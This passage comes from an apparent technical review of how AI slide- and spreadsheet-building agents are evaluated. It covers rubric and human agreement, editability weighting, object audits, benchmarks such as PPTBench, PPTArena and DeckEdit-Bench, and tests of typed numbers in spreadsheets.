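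The evidence for this is thin. The two Claude Opus configurations are practically tied, with Elo ratings of 887.5 and 885.5. Raters only modestly preferred MiMo's specialised slides, and Qwen scored MiMo's two workflows almost equally under the same rubric, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of judge. GPT-5.5 in Codex is the only case where the raters' preference is large enough that the 95% intervals of the two ratings don't overlap, and both judges agree with the raters there.

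The raters didn't penalise the missing connectors heavily, which is more striking because they saw a short object audit of each slide as well as its picture, and their instructions asked them to consider looks and editability together. They may have noticed the loss and decided that better text and layout outweighed it, or they may have misread the audits. A typical specialised slide from GPT-5.5 in Codex has 172 shapes besides its connectors and text boxes, compared with 80 on a direct slide, and a rater could easily assume that the slide with more shapes was more editable. Having other raters judge the same slides without the audits would show whether the audits affected the ratings.

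### How a 0.958 correlation can coexist with 59% agreement

Across the ten configurations, the correlation between the average rubric score and the human Elo rating is 0.958. It can be this high despite the disagreements over workflow because it mostly reflects which model made the slide. The GPT-5.5 configurations are far ahead of the rest on both measures. Differences between the five pairs of model and harness account for about 95% of the variance in the rubric averages and 97% in Elo.

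The differences between workflows are therefore too small to affect the correlation much. If the rubric had reversed every one of them, so that a gain of 3.2 points became a loss of 3.2 points, the correlation would still be about 0.92. So a benchmark can rank models almost exactly as people do and still be a poor guide to which workflow people prefer.

Two raters who compared the same pair of slides agreed only 59% of the time, though this figure is rough because only 154 pairs had more than one rater. Averaging many such noisy choices can still produce a stable ranking. Ignoring ties, suppose that each rater independently picks the better slide with probability *p*. Two raters then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.59 when *p* is about 0.71. At that rate, the majority of 25 raters would be right about 99% of the time, and every configuration in the benchmark appeared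 in more than 300 comparisons.

GPT-5.4, the judge, agreed with individual raters' choices 72% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 59% of the time. This may overstate the gap, because the 72% excludes ties and the 59% may include them. When ties count as a third possible answer, the judge's agreement falls to between 51% and 53%. Its agreement was also lower on the comparisons that matter most here, in which both slides came from the same model and harness and differed only in workflow. It agreed with 65% of the raters' choices on those, compared with 75% on the others.

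### How much the weight on editability matters

The 25 points for editability are a choice, and a different number could change which workflow wins. Let *F* be the change in the combined score for the other four parts, which are worth 75 points, and let Δ*E* be the change in editability. If editability is worth *w* points instead of 25, and the other parts share the rest in their old proportions, the specialised workflow changes the total by

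(100 − *w*) × *F* / 75 + *w* × Δ*E* / 25.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, *F* is +5.23 and Δ*E* is −2.07. The total change is zero when *w* is 45.8, so the direct workflow would score higher only if editability were worth nearly half of all the points.

For the other pairs, the direct workflow scores higher even when editability is given much less weight. GPT-5.5 in Claude Code does better with the direct workflow when editability is worth more than 7.2 points, and MiMo-v2.5 does when it is worth more than 0.9. Claude Opus 4.6 does better with the direct workflow at any weight, because its specialised slides also scored very slightly lower on the other four parts.

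Fan and colleagues describe these thresholds as far from the default weight, but MiniMax-M3's threshold is 25.3, almost exactly the default. Its result of "no change" depends entirely on the weight, because it would gain significantly from the specialised workflow with 15 points for editability and lose significantly with 35.

The ranking of all ten configurations is much steadier. Its rank correlation with the default ranking is at least 0.95 for every editability weight that Fan and colleagues tried between 10 and 40. Its correlation with human Elo falls as the weight rises, from 0.975 at 10 points to 0.900 at 40. The raters' preferences fit a rubric that gives little weight to editability, even though they were asked to consider it.

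Changing the weight doesn't test whether the judge deducted enough for missing connectors. If the judge had taken 5.2 points off the specialised slides from GPT-5.5 in Codex, instead of 2.1, the workflow's advantage would have disappeared at the default weight. That deduction would be easy to defend for a flowchart that people expect to rearrange. Choosing the right deduction would require knowing how much extra work the missing connectors cause, and Fan and colleagues didn't have anyone edit the slides.

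### An editable slide with its arrows reversed

One slide from GPT-5.5 in Codex has the opposite problem. In the source figure, a system for restoring damaged video runs from left to right through an encoder, an attention module and two decoders. The agent used the direct workflow and reproduced the boxes, frames and colours almost perfectly, but it pointed nearly every arrow backwards.

The slide has plenty of native text boxes, shapes and connectors, and no pictures. It got 22 of the 25 points for editability, above the configuration's average of 20.7, but only 10 of 30 for meaning and relations. With these two scores and full marks on everything else, a slide would total 77, which is still above the configuration's average of 74.2. Reporting the scores separately makes the fault visible. Another option is to grade individual errors. *PPTBench* (2026) gives an incorrect number six times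 the base severity of a wrong font size.

Arrowheads are part of a line's style, so a user can reverse an arrow without redrawing it, but only after noticing that it points the wrong way. Attached connectors could help a grader notice, because a program could read which box each arrow leaves and which it enters, then compare that list with one a person had made from the source figure. With freeform arrows, the program would first have to work out from the coordinates which boxes each arrow was meant to join.

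## Why counting editable objects is not enough

An object audit shows whether a slide has a native chart and how many arrows a diagram has, but it doesn't show whether the chart contains the right numbers or the arrows join the right boxes. Two studies from autumn 2026, in which AI systems rebuilt slides from images, illustrate this limit. Chen and colleagues counted the native charts and tables that their system, Slide2PPT, produced, and warned against overinterpreting the totals. In the September 2026 *PPTBench*, Wang, Chi and colleagues compared rebuilt diagrams with the originals. The agents usually produced valid PowerPoint files, but fewer than a third of the files passed every check. Most failures were due to a wrong step or connection.

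### From an image to typed records

A model that rebuilds a slide with a python-pptx script has to work out what is on the slide and write working code to draw it. Slide2PPT separates these jobs. The model writes a list of *typed records*, one for each object, and a fixed program turns each record into a PowerPoint object. Chen and colleagues call this program a renderer, although it produces a PowerPoint file rather than a picture.

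Each record has an identifier, a position on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in both directions, and a type, which can be text box, shape, image, connector, table or chart. The type determines the remaining fields. A table record has fields for cells, a connector record has fields for the shapes at its two ends, and a chart record has fields for data series. For the sales slide described earlier, the chart record would hold the three region names and the values 46, 35 and 27. None of the six types is a placeholder, so the slide's title would become an ordinary text box, and an audit with the same six categories would miss the loss of the placeholder.

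Slide2PPT's main benefit is reliability. Across 108 images and ten models, it produced a readable file all 1,080 times, while direct code did so 506 times. But when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code directly, its slides matched the layout of the originals better than its first drafts in Slide2PPT did, scoring 0.77 against 0.60.

Slide2PPT then corrects its drafts. It renders the slide, and the model marks the regions where the rendered image differs from the original. The model revises the records for objects in those regions, then revises the whole slide. This cycle can run up to three times. The system keeps a regional revision if at least two of three image-similarity measures improve and the third doesn't get much worse. It keeps a revision of the whole slide only if the three measures improve on average.

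Across five models and 80 scientific figures, these corrections raised the average score for matching text boxes from 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on all 80 figures, but MiniMax-M3 improved on 35 and got worse on 34.

The rules for keeping a revision depend only on the picture. A revision can change object types, so one that replaced a native chart with a closer-looking set of rectangles could pass. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the number of native objects changed during correction, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

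### What the totals leave open

Slide2PPT produced 77 native charts and 126 native tables from the 80 figures, while direct code produced 24 charts and 40 tables. Failed scripts explain only part of the gap.

It is harder to tell whether 77 charts is a good result, because the totals don't include how many charts there should have been. Five models and 80 figures make 400 files, so at most about one file in five has a chart. If 16 of the original figures contained one chart each, the models could have rebuilt 80 charts, and 77 would be nearly all of them. If 60 figures did, 77 would be about a quarter.

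Totals can also be too high because they include objects of the wrong type or, as Chen and colleagues warn, because an object has been split into too many pieces. For example, a model might rebuild the sales table as two tables side by side, one with the region names and one with the figures. The audit would then count two native tables instead of one, and a user adding a region would have to insert a row in both.

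An audit can reveal problems that image scores miss. WPS AIPPT, a commercial service that converts images to PowerPoint, did better than Slide2PPT on two of five measures of visual similarity. It scored 0.85 against 0.80 for structural similarity, and 0.13 against 0.15 for visible differences, where lower is better. The two tied on one measure, and Slide2PPT did better on the other two and at recovering text. WPS AIPPT also made more native tables than Slide2PPT, but it made no native charts. The image scores don't reveal this. An audit reveals it immediately if charts and tables are counted separately, because a combined total would hide the missing charts.

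Chen and colleagues couldn't verify which versions or computing budgets the outside tools used, so the comparison is better evidence about these files than about the methods that produced them.

### When a higher count means a worse file

Zheng and colleagues, who developed SLIDEFORGE, used a cruder count to check whether decks stayed editable after a change of style. They counted every object that wasn't a picture as editable and compared the total with the original deck's. They did the same for AutoPresent, which generates slides through code, and for a system in which the image model GPT-Image-2 draws the restyled slide and Claude Opus 4.7 turns the picture back into a PowerPoint file.

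| Deck | Editable objects per slide | Share of slide area they cover | Count relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2 | 62.4% | 1.000 |
| SLIDEFORGE | 72.8 | 49.7% | 1.349 |
| GPT-Image-2 and Claude | 32.4 | 31.6% | 0.696 |
| AutoPresent | 11.9 | 50.2% | 0.266 |

The average number of objects rose by only 2%, although Zheng and colleagues present the 1.349 as a sign that SLIDEFORGE surpasses the original deck. The 1.349 is probably an average of the ratios for individual decks, in which a deck that goes from five objects to ten counts as much as one that goes from 100 to 200. The share of the slide that editable objects cover fell by about a fifth. AutoPresent's editable objects cover slightly more of the slide than SLIDEFORGE's, with a sixth as many objects.

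Some of the extra objects may be an improvement, because SLIDEFORGE can rebuild a flat diagram as a group of shapes. The low counts for the other two systems are also good evidence that they turned much of the content into pictures. But a higher count does not always mean a better file. By this definition, the loose-shape version of the sales slide has 23 editable objects and the native version has three, so the version that is harder to edit would score 7.7 times as high.

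Readers also can't tell from the count whether the charts kept their underlying data, because a chart with a data sheet and a single rectangle each add one. Zheng and colleagues write that charts in a restyled deck keep their data, but their method converts "data-critical charts" to images.

### Native charts with wrong numbers

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often their native charts contained wrong values, but research on reading data from chart images gives some idea of the risk.

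*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash turns charts into tables. The model got the rows, columns and headers right for 194 of 200 charts. To test the values, the researchers drew 50 other charts twice, once with printed value labels and once without, and had the model fill in the whole table for each version. The average error was 1.3% with labels and 7.2% without.

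If the chart on the sales slide had no labels, an error of 7% would turn North's 46 into about 43 or 49. At the scale used earlier, the column would be about a sixth of an inch too short or too tall. An audit would still report a native chart with three values, and the slide would look normal to anyone who hadn't seen the original. He and colleagues point out that users easily spot errors in a table's structure but rarely notice errors in its numbers.

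Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may well read simple charts more accurately, but dense charts are still difficult for some of them. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scatter plots with many points. For every model, the share of extracted points that matched a real marker was lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first, by 10 to 22 percentage points on charts from biomedical papers. Gaps in the human annotations explain part of the drop, but a smaller drop also appeared on artificial charts for which the researchers knew every point.

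Sometimes the models stopped reading points from the image and instead copied an earlier series or filled in a regular grid. A detector flagged patterns like these in 10% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs for real scatter plots and 71% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. The invented points were in the correct format, so a format check would accept them, as would a program that builds native charts from a list of points.

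Goel and colleagues found that asking a model for more points made it add more false ones. They left part of the plotting area empty in 60 artificial charts. GPT-5.6 Luna placed 9 points in those empty areas with the ordinary prompt, and 651 when the prompt also stated a minimum number of points. Rewarding an agent for the number of native objects in a slide could have a similar effect.

These were scatter plots with dozens or hundreds of points, so the results don't carry over directly to a business slide with three columns. But small edits can also go wrong. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025) found that models asked to add a bar to a chart sometimes gave the new bar the wrong value or shifted the axis scale.

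The only reliable check is to compare the chart's data with its source. This is easy if an agent made the chart from a spreadsheet, because a program can compare the numbers. If the source is an image without labels, somebody has to measure the image to get the numbers.

### Two benchmarks called PPTBench

In December 2025, Huang, Liu and colleagues published a different benchmark, also called *PPTBench*, with 4,439 tasks based on 958 government presentations. The tasks include finding elements on a slide, answering questions about its content, making specified changes and generating new slides. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 76.79 overall. The best score on the September 2026 benchmark is 77.34, so readers can't tell which test a score of "about 77 on PPTBench" refers to.

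The two scores have little in common. For tasks that change a slide, the older benchmark makes a simplified record of the edited slide, listing each object's type, text, position and style, and every property has to match the expected answer. This is stricter than counting objects, but the record doesn't include where lines of text break.

### The four stages of the September benchmark

Wang and colleagues collected 500 flow diagrams from research papers. An agent gets an image of one of these diagrams and has to rebuild it on one slide from native objects. It may reuse only the pictures that the researchers have approved for elements that PowerPoint's own shapes can't reasonably reproduce.

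| Stage | What it checks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| File | The file opens and renders, has one slide and at least three native objects, and doesn't use a copy of the original image | Failure gives zero |
| Meaning | Steps, labels and connections match the original, including the direction of each arrow | Failure gives zero |
| Legibility | Severe damage affects no more than 30% of the figure, and no more than half of the text boxes overflow, overlap or break badly | Failure gives zero |
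| Detail | Layout (30 points), text (40) and graphics (30) | Each kind of defect costs points |

The three stages that can set the score to zero are *gates*. If *g* is 1 for a gate that the slide passes and 0 for one that it fails, the total is

*g*(file) × *g*(meaning) × *g*(legibility) × (layout + text + graphics).

A program runs the file check. GPT-5.6 Luna judges the other stages in three separate rounds, and a slide has to pass both judged gates in at least two rounds. In the detail stage, the deduction for a defect depends on how serious it is and how much of the diagram it affects, so a fault in four of four boxes leads to a larger deduction than the same fault in four of forty.

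### Valid files with wrong connections

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in 36 configurations, varying the harness and the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting had the best average, 77.34, and the median configuration scored 24.38. Of the 18,000 slides, 31.74% passed all the gates.

Slides seldom failed the file check; GPT-6 Astra failed it on only 71 of 2,500. Most failures came from the check on meaning. In one slide by GPT-6 Astra, the colours and layout match the original, but the "NO" branch after a decision leads nowhere and another link points backwards. In another, the agent replaced a U-shaped feedback path below a box labelled "Update" with a short upward arrow. The slide could look right at a glance, but it describes a different process. An object audit would miss the errors in both slides because each contains plenty of native text and shapes.

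The averages are low partly because the gates are strict. A single wrong connection gives a slide a score of zero, so a median of 24.38 doesn't mean that a typical slide was three-quarters wrong. Among slides that passed, the averages ranged from 63 to 97. More reasoning mainly helped slides pass the gates. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning from "low" to "high" increased its pass rate by 17.8 percentage points, but increased the average for slides that passed by only 1.4 points.

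A score of zero makes sense for a diagram that someone will publish without checking, but it is a poor measure of how much work the agent saved. The *ReFigBench* slide with reversed arrows would also get zero here, even though it is easy to fix.

The judge is good enough for broad comparisons. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on whether to pass 173 of 200 slides. But the majority would have failed 12 of the 65 slides it passed, so a pass is less reliable evidence about a single slide.

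The check on meaning can also miss bad construction, because it assesses the process as drawn and allows different ways of building it in PowerPoint. A flowchart with freeform arrows instead of attached connectors could pass and get full marks for detail.

### Text that wraps only on the page

Among the slides that passed the gates, text accounted for 53% of all points lost. The single defect that lost the most points was text that wrapped where it shouldn't. It affected 1,864 of the 5,714 slides, about a third, and took around three points off each. The judge flagged it consistently, and only 7% of cases were recorded in just one round.

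A .pptx file stores a text box's width, font, font size and words, but not where automatically wrapped lines end. The program that draws the slide works this out by adding up the widths of the letters and starting a new line when the next word doesn't fit. Suppose a label needs 1.00 inch and its box has room for 1.05. If someone opens the same file on a computer that lacks the font and substitutes one that is 8% wider, the label needs 1.08 inches and its last word drops to the next line, where it may cover something else.

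In one of the worst slides in the benchmark, by GPT-5.6 Luna, the connections were correct, but most of their labels had broken apart. "Smaller signal", for example, was spread over three lines as "Small", "er" and "signal". The slide failed the legibility gate in all three rounds. An audit of such a slide still finds the right words in a native text box at the right position.

A more elaborate audit could estimate the width of each line from the font's measurements, but this would duplicate part of what the rendering program does. Systems that build slides sometimes make a similar estimate in advance. The pipeline in *From Dead Pixels to Editable Slides* can widen a text box in proportion to the font size, so text that grows from 12 to 15 points gets a box 25% wider. The box stops widening at the edge of the slide or just before the next object, so text in a crowded diagram can still wrap.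 SLIDEFORGE renders each rebuilt element by itself, compares it with the original and repairs it if the text overflows.

Wang and colleagues used LibreOffice, which flows text differently from PowerPoint. A line that wraps in LibreOffice may fit in PowerPoint, so some of the deductions may be for faults that a PowerPoint user would never see. The safest test is to render the slide in the application its reader will use.

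### Which check finds which fault

Each row of the table below describes a slide with one fault.

| Fault | Looking at the rendered page | Object audit | Comparison with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A title wraps and covers the table below it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it if the comparison includes appearance |
| A chart is made of rectangles with the right heights | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it if it compares only pictures or values |
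| South's sales are 38 in the chart's data sheet instead of 35 | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| An arrow leads to the wrong step | Misses it unless the process is obviously absurd | Misses it | Finds it |
| An arrow touches a box but isn't attached to it | Misses it | Finds it only if it reads the connector's attachments | Misses it if it compares only pictures |

Rendering and auditing are both worth doing because each finds faults that the other misses, but a slide can pass both and still be wrong. The chart with the wrong figure for South would even pass a test that edits it, because the column would grow correctly if somebody changed the 38 to 40.

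## Testing a deck by editing it

Editing a chart shows whether its columns depend on any numbers at all, though not whether the original numbers were wrong. Editing also shows how fonts, tables and templates were set up, which can differ between two decks that look identical.

### One font change or 180

Suppose a company changes its brand font and has to update a 30-slide deck with six text boxes on each slide. If the boxes take their font from the theme, changing the theme font once updates all 180. If the author set the font by hand in every box, changing the theme font won't affect them, and somebody has to fix each one.

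Most real decks are somewhere in between. If a share *h* of the 180 boxes have a hand-set font, the update takes 1 + 180*h* changes. When *h* is 0.1, there is one change to the theme and 18 boxes to fix by hand. Those 18 boxes are hard to find in advance because they look the same as the others until the theme changes.

PowerPoint's Replace Fonts command swaps one named font for another throughout a deck. If the author set both titles and body text in Arial, and the new brand has a different font for each, the command will change both to the same font.

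A program can run this test easily by changing the theme font to something conspicuous, rendering the deck and counting the text boxes that changed. A deck can pass even if its titles aren't real title placeholders, because a loose text box often takes its font from the theme too. To check the titles, the tester could move the title on a layout and see whether the titles on the slides move with it.

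### Adding a row to a table

The sales table from the earlier example has four rows and three columns. If it is a native table, a user can add a region below North by inserting a row, and PowerPoint moves South and East down and extends the borders.

Now suppose somebody drew the table with twelve text boxes and nine lines. The user has to add three text boxes and a line, move the six boxes for South and East, and lengthen the four vertical lines. These edits involve 14 objects, and although the user can drag several boxes at once, everything has to line up again afterwards.

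An automatic test fails on the drawn table because there is no table object to insert a row into. An object audit would have found this with less effort. Editing tests are more useful when the right object exists but doesn't work, as with a theme that no text inherits from or a spreadsheet formula that leaves out one of its inputs.

### PPTArena's two judges

The same edits can also test an agent, which can do what the user asked and still leave the deck harder to edit. If asked to change the font in the 30-slide deck, an agent might set the new font separately in each of the 180 text boxes. The slides would look right, but the next font change would take 180 edits.

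*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that can in principle detect this. It has 100 decks with 2,125 slides, and each task comes with an instruction and a finished deck that shows the intended result. The first version, from December 2025, reports over 800 edits. A later version, which the results below come from, reports 1,340. According to *EditPPT*, the released source decks contain only 999 slides, so the 2,125 may include the finished decks.

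Two language models score each result from 0 to 5. The judge for *instruction following* gets JSON and XML summaries of the structural differences between the original deck, the agent's deck and the finished deck. The judge for *visual quality* gets images of the slides instead. Both also get a list of requirements for the task, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked.

Ofengenden and colleagues tested what happens when the judge for instruction following isn't given the structural differences. Its average score rose from 2.36 to 3.76, which they interpret as inflation. They may be right, but the average score for visual quality also rose, from 2.40 to 4.54, and the judge for visual quality isn't supposed to be given the structural differences in either setup, so something else probably changed between the two.

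Human ratings don't settle the question either. On a tenth of the benchmark, 25 experts gave the agent PPTPilot an average of 3.86 for instruction following, which is closer to the judge's score without the structural differences. The samples may not be comparable. If they are, either the judge was too strict when given the structural differences or the experts missed faults that those differences revealed.

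### How agents handle themes and masters

PPTArena's "styling" category covers themes, backgrounds and slide masters. It has 413 edits in 29 decks, some of which also count towards other categories. The table shows the scores GPT-5.2 gave to PPTPilot, which Ofengenden and colleagues built themselves, and to two commercial systems.

| System | Instruction following, all edits | Instruction following, styling | Visual quality, styling |
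|---|---|---|---|
| PPTPilot | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.07 | 2.41 | 2.44 |
| ChatGPT | 1.21 | 0.91 | 1.89 |

All three systems score below half marks for following styling instructions. This is PPTPilot's worst category, and the only large one in which another system scores higher. The comparison between ChatGPT and Gemini CLI is uncertain. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the whole benchmark instead, ChatGPT's score for instruction following rose to 1.97, slightly above Gemini CLI's 1.92.

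PPTPilot can edit a deck with python-pptx or by rewriting the file's XML. The library is reliable for repetitive work such as translating every slide, but it gives little control over themes and masters. Rewriting the XML gives that control, but it also makes it possible to edit the master by mistake. Ofengenden and colleagues found that PPTPilot sometimes does this when the user wanted a change on one slide, which can also change other slides that inherit from the master.

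Agents that use PowerPoint's own menus avoid some of this, because the application handles masters and themes itself. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared editing the file with code to clicking through PowerPoint in a browser, on 120 tasks in 12 decks. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 62% of the tasks with code and 45% by clicking. People completed 80%. But the coding agent struggled when asked to apply a new theme to an entire deck and keep its greenish backgrounds, a task that at least one of the clicking agents managed.

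These results are for models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. PPTArena also doesn't report scores for masters separately from themes and backgrounds, so a system could score well on styling by getting the backgrounds right.

### Leaving the rest of the deck alone

An edit can also go wrong on slides that nobody asked the agent to touch. In a long deck the user may not notice.

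Gandhi and colleagues deduct points for this. Their scoring program compares the original file with the edited one and can detect slides that the agent added, removed or changed without being asked. It also reads animations and transitions from the XML, since these don't show in a screenshot. Each task has critical checks, which cover the request itself, and non-critical checks, which cover unwanted changes and style. If *C* and *N* are the average scores on the two kinds of check, the combined score is

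max(0, *C* − 0.3 × (1 − *N*)).

An agent that does everything the user asked gets 0.85 if it fails half of the non-critical checks and 0.7 if it fails all of them. This is lenient if the failures include damage to other slides, though a task counts as completed only with a score of 1.

*EditPPT* introduces a stricter benchmark, DeckEdit-Bench, with 183 tasks on 28 decks. For each task, people labelled every shape on the relevant slides. *Target* shapes must change, *forbidden* shapes must stay as they were, and *acceptable* shapes may change in specified ways. For example, if the request is to change the font of all body text, footnotes might be acceptable, so the agent may change their font or leave it, but may not change their size. Fixed rules alone grade 157 of the tasks, and a language model helps grade the other 26.

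The table shows some of the results. "Undamaged" is the share of correctly targeted slides on which nothing else changed improperly. "Wrong slides" is the share of all changed slides that the agent shouldn't have touched.

| System and model | Tasks completed | Undamaged | Wrong slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditPPT, gpt-6-sol | 74.9% | 98.1% | 0.42% |
| EditPPT, Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 97.6% | 0.30% |
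| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 93.9% | 0.88% |
| PPTPilot, gpt-6-sol | 51.4% | 98.3% | 0.68% |
| Talk to Your Slides, gpt-6-sol | 35.5% | 93.6% | 6.23% |

PPTPilot has the highest figure for undamaged slides in this table but completes only half the tasks. It returned no modified deck for 36 of the 183 tasks, and a deck that isn't modified can't be damaged, so the two columns need to be read together.

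EditPPT works out which shapes to change before it edits anything, then passes the work to specialised agents that can use only certain tools. When a single agent with all the tools replaced the specialists, it changed 98 slides that it should have left alone, compared with 9 for the full system. Most of these mistakes came from conditional requests, where the agent also changed slides that didn't meet the condition. EditPPT was more expensive than Claude Code, at $0.92 per task compared with $0.39 when both used Sonnet 5.

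Long decks are harder for every system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 completed 84% of tasks on decks of 11 to 30 slides but 56% on longer ones, partly because missing one slide fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 99% chance of getting each slide right would get all 30 slides in the font example right only 74% of the time.

DeckEdit-Bench's labels specify only the deck's final state, so setting 180 fonts by hand would probably get as much credit as changing the theme. A theme change could even lose points if it also affected text that the request didn't cover. A tester could distinguish the two methods by changing the theme font again after the agent has finished and counting how many text boxes update.

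The rules also can't detect text that overflows its box. In a separate check of 3,149 slides whose appearance had changed, *EditPPT* reports new visual defects on 116. Raters looked at 88 of those and confirmed a defect on 72. The overall defect rate is low, but even one defect may be unacceptable in a deck for a client.

### Restyling a whole deck

Restyling changes nearly every object, so "leave the rest alone" isn't much of a test. It makes more sense to ask whether people can still edit the result. Zheng and colleagues measured this for SLIDEFORGE with two ratios:

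*R*ₐ = (total area of the editable shapes) / (number of slides × area of one slide)

*R*ₙ = (number of editable shapes in the restyled deck) / (number in the original)

In this test, 89 academic decks were restyled to look industrial, warm or financial. The ratios are the same ones used in the earlier comparison, where SLIDEFORGE scored 0.497 for share of slide area and 1.349 for relative count.

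Every shape that isn't a picture counts as editable, so a chart drawn from rectangles passes and even raises *R*ₙ more than a native chart does.

The area ratio has a similar problem. It adds up the areas of all the boxes, so it counts any overlap between two shapes twice. A slide-sized rectangle behind everything else would raise that slide's ratio by 1.0.

Zheng and colleagues also opened a restyled deck in an editor next to the original, which is closer to a change test. They write that a user could revise the wording, recolour a shape or update a number. This is one example, and their ratings of individual edits suggest that charts and tables are harder to change than text. Of 431 text changes, 92% scored at least 3, compared with 8 of 11 changes to charts and tables.

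Themes let people change a well-built deck's fonts and colours with a single edit. SLIDEFORGE took an average of 18 minutes and $4.59 to restyle a six-slide deck. That can be worth it for decks full of screenshots and hand-set colours, which a new theme would barely change, and SLIDEFORGE also makes new backgrounds. But someone will probably want to restyle the deck again, so a good test would change one of the theme's colours afterwards and count the shapes that change with it. A deck with hundreds of hand-coloured shapes would fail, even with an *R*ₙ of 1.349.

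### Why not just edit the picture?

Image models can now edit a flat slide on request, which raises the question of whether any of this structure is still necessary. A user who wants a different title can ask for one, and the model redraws the slide with it. On this view, only people who have to edit the slide themselves need text boxes.

Image models edit slides well enough to be a serious option. In *InfoVis*, GPT-4.1 gives each edit two scores from 0 to 10, one for making the requested change and one for preserving everything else, and the lower score counts. GPT-Image-2 averages 9.80, Nano-Banana-2 9.70, and InfoVis, a much smaller model, 9.13. Image models can also make changes that are awkward in PowerPoint, such as replacing an illustration with a new one that matches the rest of the slide.

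Changing exact numbers in a chart is harder. To change North's sales from 46 to 52, the model has to redraw the column 13% taller and correct the label, with no data sheet to work from. None of the benchmark's nine kinds of edit involves putting a new value in a chart, so the high scores don't measure this. In one of its published failures, InfoVis had to copy a supplied chart onto a new slide, but it garbled the legend entries, got the axis labels wrong and arranged the bars differently.

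A wrong digit also has little effect on the benchmark's score for text on newly generated slides, which is

10 − 9 × (character errors) / (characters required), with a minimum of 1.

If a slide needs 300 characters and the model writes 64 instead of 46, it makes two errors and scores 9.94. Edited slides don't get this score. Instead, GPT-4.1 compares the two pictures, and it could easily miss a changed digit in a dense table.

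**Regions that should stay the same** can change because the model redraws the entire slide. In another published failure, the user asked InfoVis to replace two line graphs on the left with scatter plots. It drew four plots and removed a table on the right. The average scores suggest that mistakes this bad are rare, but small risks add up over a deck. If each redrawn slide has a 1% chance of an unwanted change, a font change across 30 slides has a 26% chance of causing at least one.

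For small edits, a partial fix is to have software paste the untouched parts of the original picture back over the new one. This doesn't work for a font change, which affects text all over the slide. In a .pptx file, a program can compare the objects directly and list exactly what changed.

The objection is weakest when the deck will later be used in PowerPoint. *InfoVis* describes an export step that reads the text in the picture, erases it and puts text boxes in its place. Charts and tables stay as images, so a colleague can correct a title but has to redraw the chart or use an image model to change a sales figure. The system's decks scored 27.09 for looks on SlidesGen-Bench, just behind the leader's 27.28, but *InfoVis* gives no result for that benchmark's editability test.

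Image editing is a reasonable way to reword a few slides if the person making the change has access to the image model and checks the result, but it is a poor way to maintain a quarterly sales deck. An agent can also combine native objects and generated images in one slide, keeping the text, tables and charts native and using an image model for the illustrations and background. SLIDEFORGE does roughly this, except that it also turns the most important charts into pictures.

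## Spreadsheets with typed-in results instead of formulas

The figures in a quarterly sales deck usually come from a spreadsheet, where structural defects can be even harder to see. A cell normally shows only its value, so a typed number looks exactly like one that Excel calculated.

### Three sheets and two changes

Three workbooks each show revenue of 1,000,000 and overheads of 260,000. Each has an assumptions sheet, where a labelled cell gives overheads as 0.26 of revenue. The workbooks differ only in what the cell showing 260,000 contains.

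| Workbook | Overheads cell | At the start | Revenue raised to 1,200,000 | Ratio then raised to 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 260000 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Half-linked | Revenue × 0.26 | 260,000 | 312,000 | 312,000 |
| Linked | Revenue × the ratio on the assumptions sheet | 260,000 | 312,000 | 336,000 |

A tester needs to change both revenue and the ratio to tell the three workbooks apart. If only revenue changes, the half-linked and linked workbooks still give the same result, and if only the ratio changes, the typed and half-linked workbooks do.

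The half-linked workbook is the easiest to trust by mistake, because someone who raises revenue sees overheads change and may assume that everything works. After the second change, its assumptions sheet shows 28% but the overheads cell still uses 26%, so profit is 24,000 too high.

Agents make this mistake. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl et al., 2026) describes a workbook in which Claude's Excel add-in had to calculate selling and administrative costs as a share of revenue. The add-in typed 0.26 into the formula instead of referring to the table of assumptions.

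### How a program finds typed numbers

A formula audit is the spreadsheet version of an object audit. The program first checks whether each cell holds a formula or only a value. A lone number in a row of formulas is suspicious. The program then splits each formula into references, functions, operators and constants. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, turns =123+345 into =Number+Number. The half-linked formula would become =Reference×Number and the linked one =Reference×Reference, so the typed ratio is easy to find.

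Many constants belong in formulas, though. A year has 12 months, a growth formula needs the 1 in 1 + *g*, and ROUND needs a number of decimal places. One task in *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, spreads a daily average cost over weekdays only, so each weekday's cost is 7/5 of the average. A list of permitted numbers would prevent these false alarms, but it would also hide real faults, since a 12 could be the months in a year or a supplier's minimum order.

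It isn't always obvious which numbers should be inputs. Yen and colleagues describe a formula that adds 2% to a loan's interest rate if debt is more than four times earnings, and 1% if it is more than three times. They improve it by moving the 2% and 1% to labelled cells, but the corrected formula still contains the 4 and the 3. If the lender might renegotiate those limits, they should be inputs too.

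Source data also causes false alarms. Past sales, bank balances and exchange rates have to be entered somewhere in the workbook, often by copying and pasting. A row with three years of actual sales followed by five years of forecasts should change from numbers to formulas where the forecasts begin. An audit that only counted typed numbers would penalise a workbook for containing a lot of data.

An audit can also miss a typed result when a formula refers to it. If the overheads cell refers to a cell on another sheet where somebody typed 260000, the overheads cell still contains a formula, so it looks correct. A change test exposes the problem, because overheads stay the same when revenue rises.

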